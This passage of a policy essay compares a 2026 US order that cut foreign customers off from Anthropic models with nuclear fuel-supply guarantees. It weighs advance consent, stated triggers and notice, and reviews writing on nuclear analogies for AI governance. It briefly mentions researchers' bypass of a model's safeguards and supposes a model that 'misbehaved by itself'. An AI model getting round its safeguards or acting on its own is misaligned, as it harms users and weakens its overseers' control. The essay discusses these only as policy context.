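The two clauses with no equivalent for AI are the ones the fuel bank uses to judge a country's conduct. Fuel buyers already had a record with the IAEA's inspectors and Board, but C has no such record. Until an outside body can establish one, the supplier will decide whether C has behaved well.

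### The June order under the rewritten rules

On 12 June 2026 C's hospitals and banks would have met the first condition within a day. Most of them would then have failed the market test, because Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, as did its competitors' models. The most likely exception is a bank's security team that had access to Mythos 5, whose hacking abilities, by Anthropic's account, no other model matched. So the standby scheme would have admitted hardly anyone except users of the abilities that worried Washington most.

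C's conduct would have been irrelevant to the order. Nobody accused a foreign customer of anything, and the bypass came from researchers at an American company. The fuel rules are based on the assumption that the danger lies in what a customer might do with a sound product, but in June the government believed the product itself was faulty.

A recall is a better comparison for that than a fuel cut-off. When aviation regulators find a dangerous fault in a type of aircraft, they ground it for both domestic and foreign airlines. The June order named only foreigners, although an American could have used the same bypass. Singling out foreigners makes sense if the government mainly feared foreign intelligence services, but then C's hospitals were an unlikely target.

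Better procedures might have kept C's hospitals running. An advance promise like Britain's would have obliged Washington to exempt the hospitals by name. This was feasible, because the Commerce Department exempted named American organisations before it lifted the order. If the two sides had prepared a list of hospital accounts beforehand, Anthropic could presumably have kept those accounts switched on without checking every user's nationality.

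A duty to give reasons would also have helped. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published by Just Security, suggests that the department could publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it, and the likelihood that other models had the same weakness. A hospital could have used that information to judge whether to wait or switch. The article adds that, without broader safety rules for AI, the department may have no tool except private letters to single companies, so officials who believed the danger was urgent may have had to choose between sending a letter and doing nothing.

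### The argument over nuclear analogies

Writers had debated nuclear models for AI for years before the June order. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn 2025) gives three reasons to reject them. AI is useful across the economy, whereas the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb. AI also has no input like enriched uranium that a few states can keep from the rest. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them and Chinese companies may learn to make them. Even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls can buy time but cannot stop AI from spreading.

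Their objections are to using nuclear methods to deny others a technology, and they apply differently to a guarantee of supply. A guarantee would be unnecessary if nobody could withhold frontier AI, but one letter was enough to cut off access worldwide within hours. The second objection is right that open models catch up in the long run, but customers still have to get through the months before they do. The third objection favours customers, because a country left with a six-month-old model keeps most of what it had. That makes a fallback more useful than it would be if AI's value were all or nothing.

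Defenders of the analogy disagree about what makes it useful. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for enforceable rules with inspections. Belfield bases the analogy on physical likeness, because training a frontier model takes huge, visible and expensive data centres. Belfield adds that the case would be much weaker if AI progress stopped depending on ever more computing power.

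Backovsky and Bryson argue in *Going Nuclear?* that critics pay too much attention to the differences between the technologies. They see the IAEA as a useful model because it combines independence, legitimacy, and technical and political skill in one body. Their example is from 2003, when ElBaradei opposed the United States by telling the Security Council that inspectors had found no nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States invaded anyway, so the agency's independence produced an honest finding but did not prevent the war. Still, C needs that kind of finding from a body that its supplier does not control.

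Governments have not built that body for AI. Backovsky and Bryson describe the Global Partnership on AI, which had 29 members in 2023. The first Trump administration insisted on founding terms that kept the partnership from developing norms or policy. For the partnership's first three years, its steering committee took this to mean that its experts could not study governance at all.

An AI agency modeled on the IAEA might inherit its faults. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the Security Council's five permanent members have nuclear weapons and deny them to others, who have little control over enforcement. An AI agency led by the countries with frontier models would be open to the same complaint.

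Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI, argues instead that the analogy can be useful without close similarity because it supplies concepts, draws attention to possible failures and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The point about failures is persuasive, since it is useful to know which nuclear policies would fail for AI. But the review included only works that made recommendations for AI, so it would seldom include writers who think the nuclear record has nothing to teach. None of its four groups of studies concerns guarantees of supply.

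### Objections to a reserve and to the procedures

Most of these criticisms, when applied to supply, count against a physical reserve. Stored models become outdated and need scarce chips to run. Anyone can copy them, so a country hardly needs an international custodian to keep one. Nobody can store a hosted service. A literal LEU Bank for AI would give a country with its own chips little more than it could get by saving the latest open model to a hard disk.

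Advance consent, stated triggers and notice are promises about how officials will behave. A minister can write down the reasons for stopping supply whether the good is heavy or easy to copy. Governments could presumably learn similar procedures from Horowitz and Kahn's preferred models, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, but the fuel record adds evidence about what governments do when they have promised to supply one another and want to stop.

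Advance consent is harder to give for AI because the product keeps changing. Russia knew what it was promising to license at Angarsk, but a government that promises C future models cannot know what they will be able to do. A promise limited to the current model would be out of date within months. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index by December. A promise of continued service for named uses, such as checking prescriptions, on whichever model is then available would be safer for the supplier and more useful to C.

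Stated triggers may miss a danger that nobody foresaw. A government can keep an emergency power for such cases, provided the power lapses unless an outsider confirms the danger. Anthropic's proposed scale for bypasses shows how to describe degrees of danger without naming particular attacks. Its four criteria would not cover a model that leaked or misbehaved by itself, so officials would need to add criteria for those cases.

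Giving customers notice before withdrawing access is the hardest procedure to defend in a real emergency, because attackers also learn from the warning how long they have. AI providers can partly avoid this problem by switching off some of a model's abilities and leaving the rest, as Fable 5's filters did. Fuel suppliers never had this option, since nobody can withdraw one property of a cylinder of LEU. An AI supplier could block the dangerous function at once and give a hospital two weeks' notice before restricting anything else. This depends on the filters working, which was in dispute in June.
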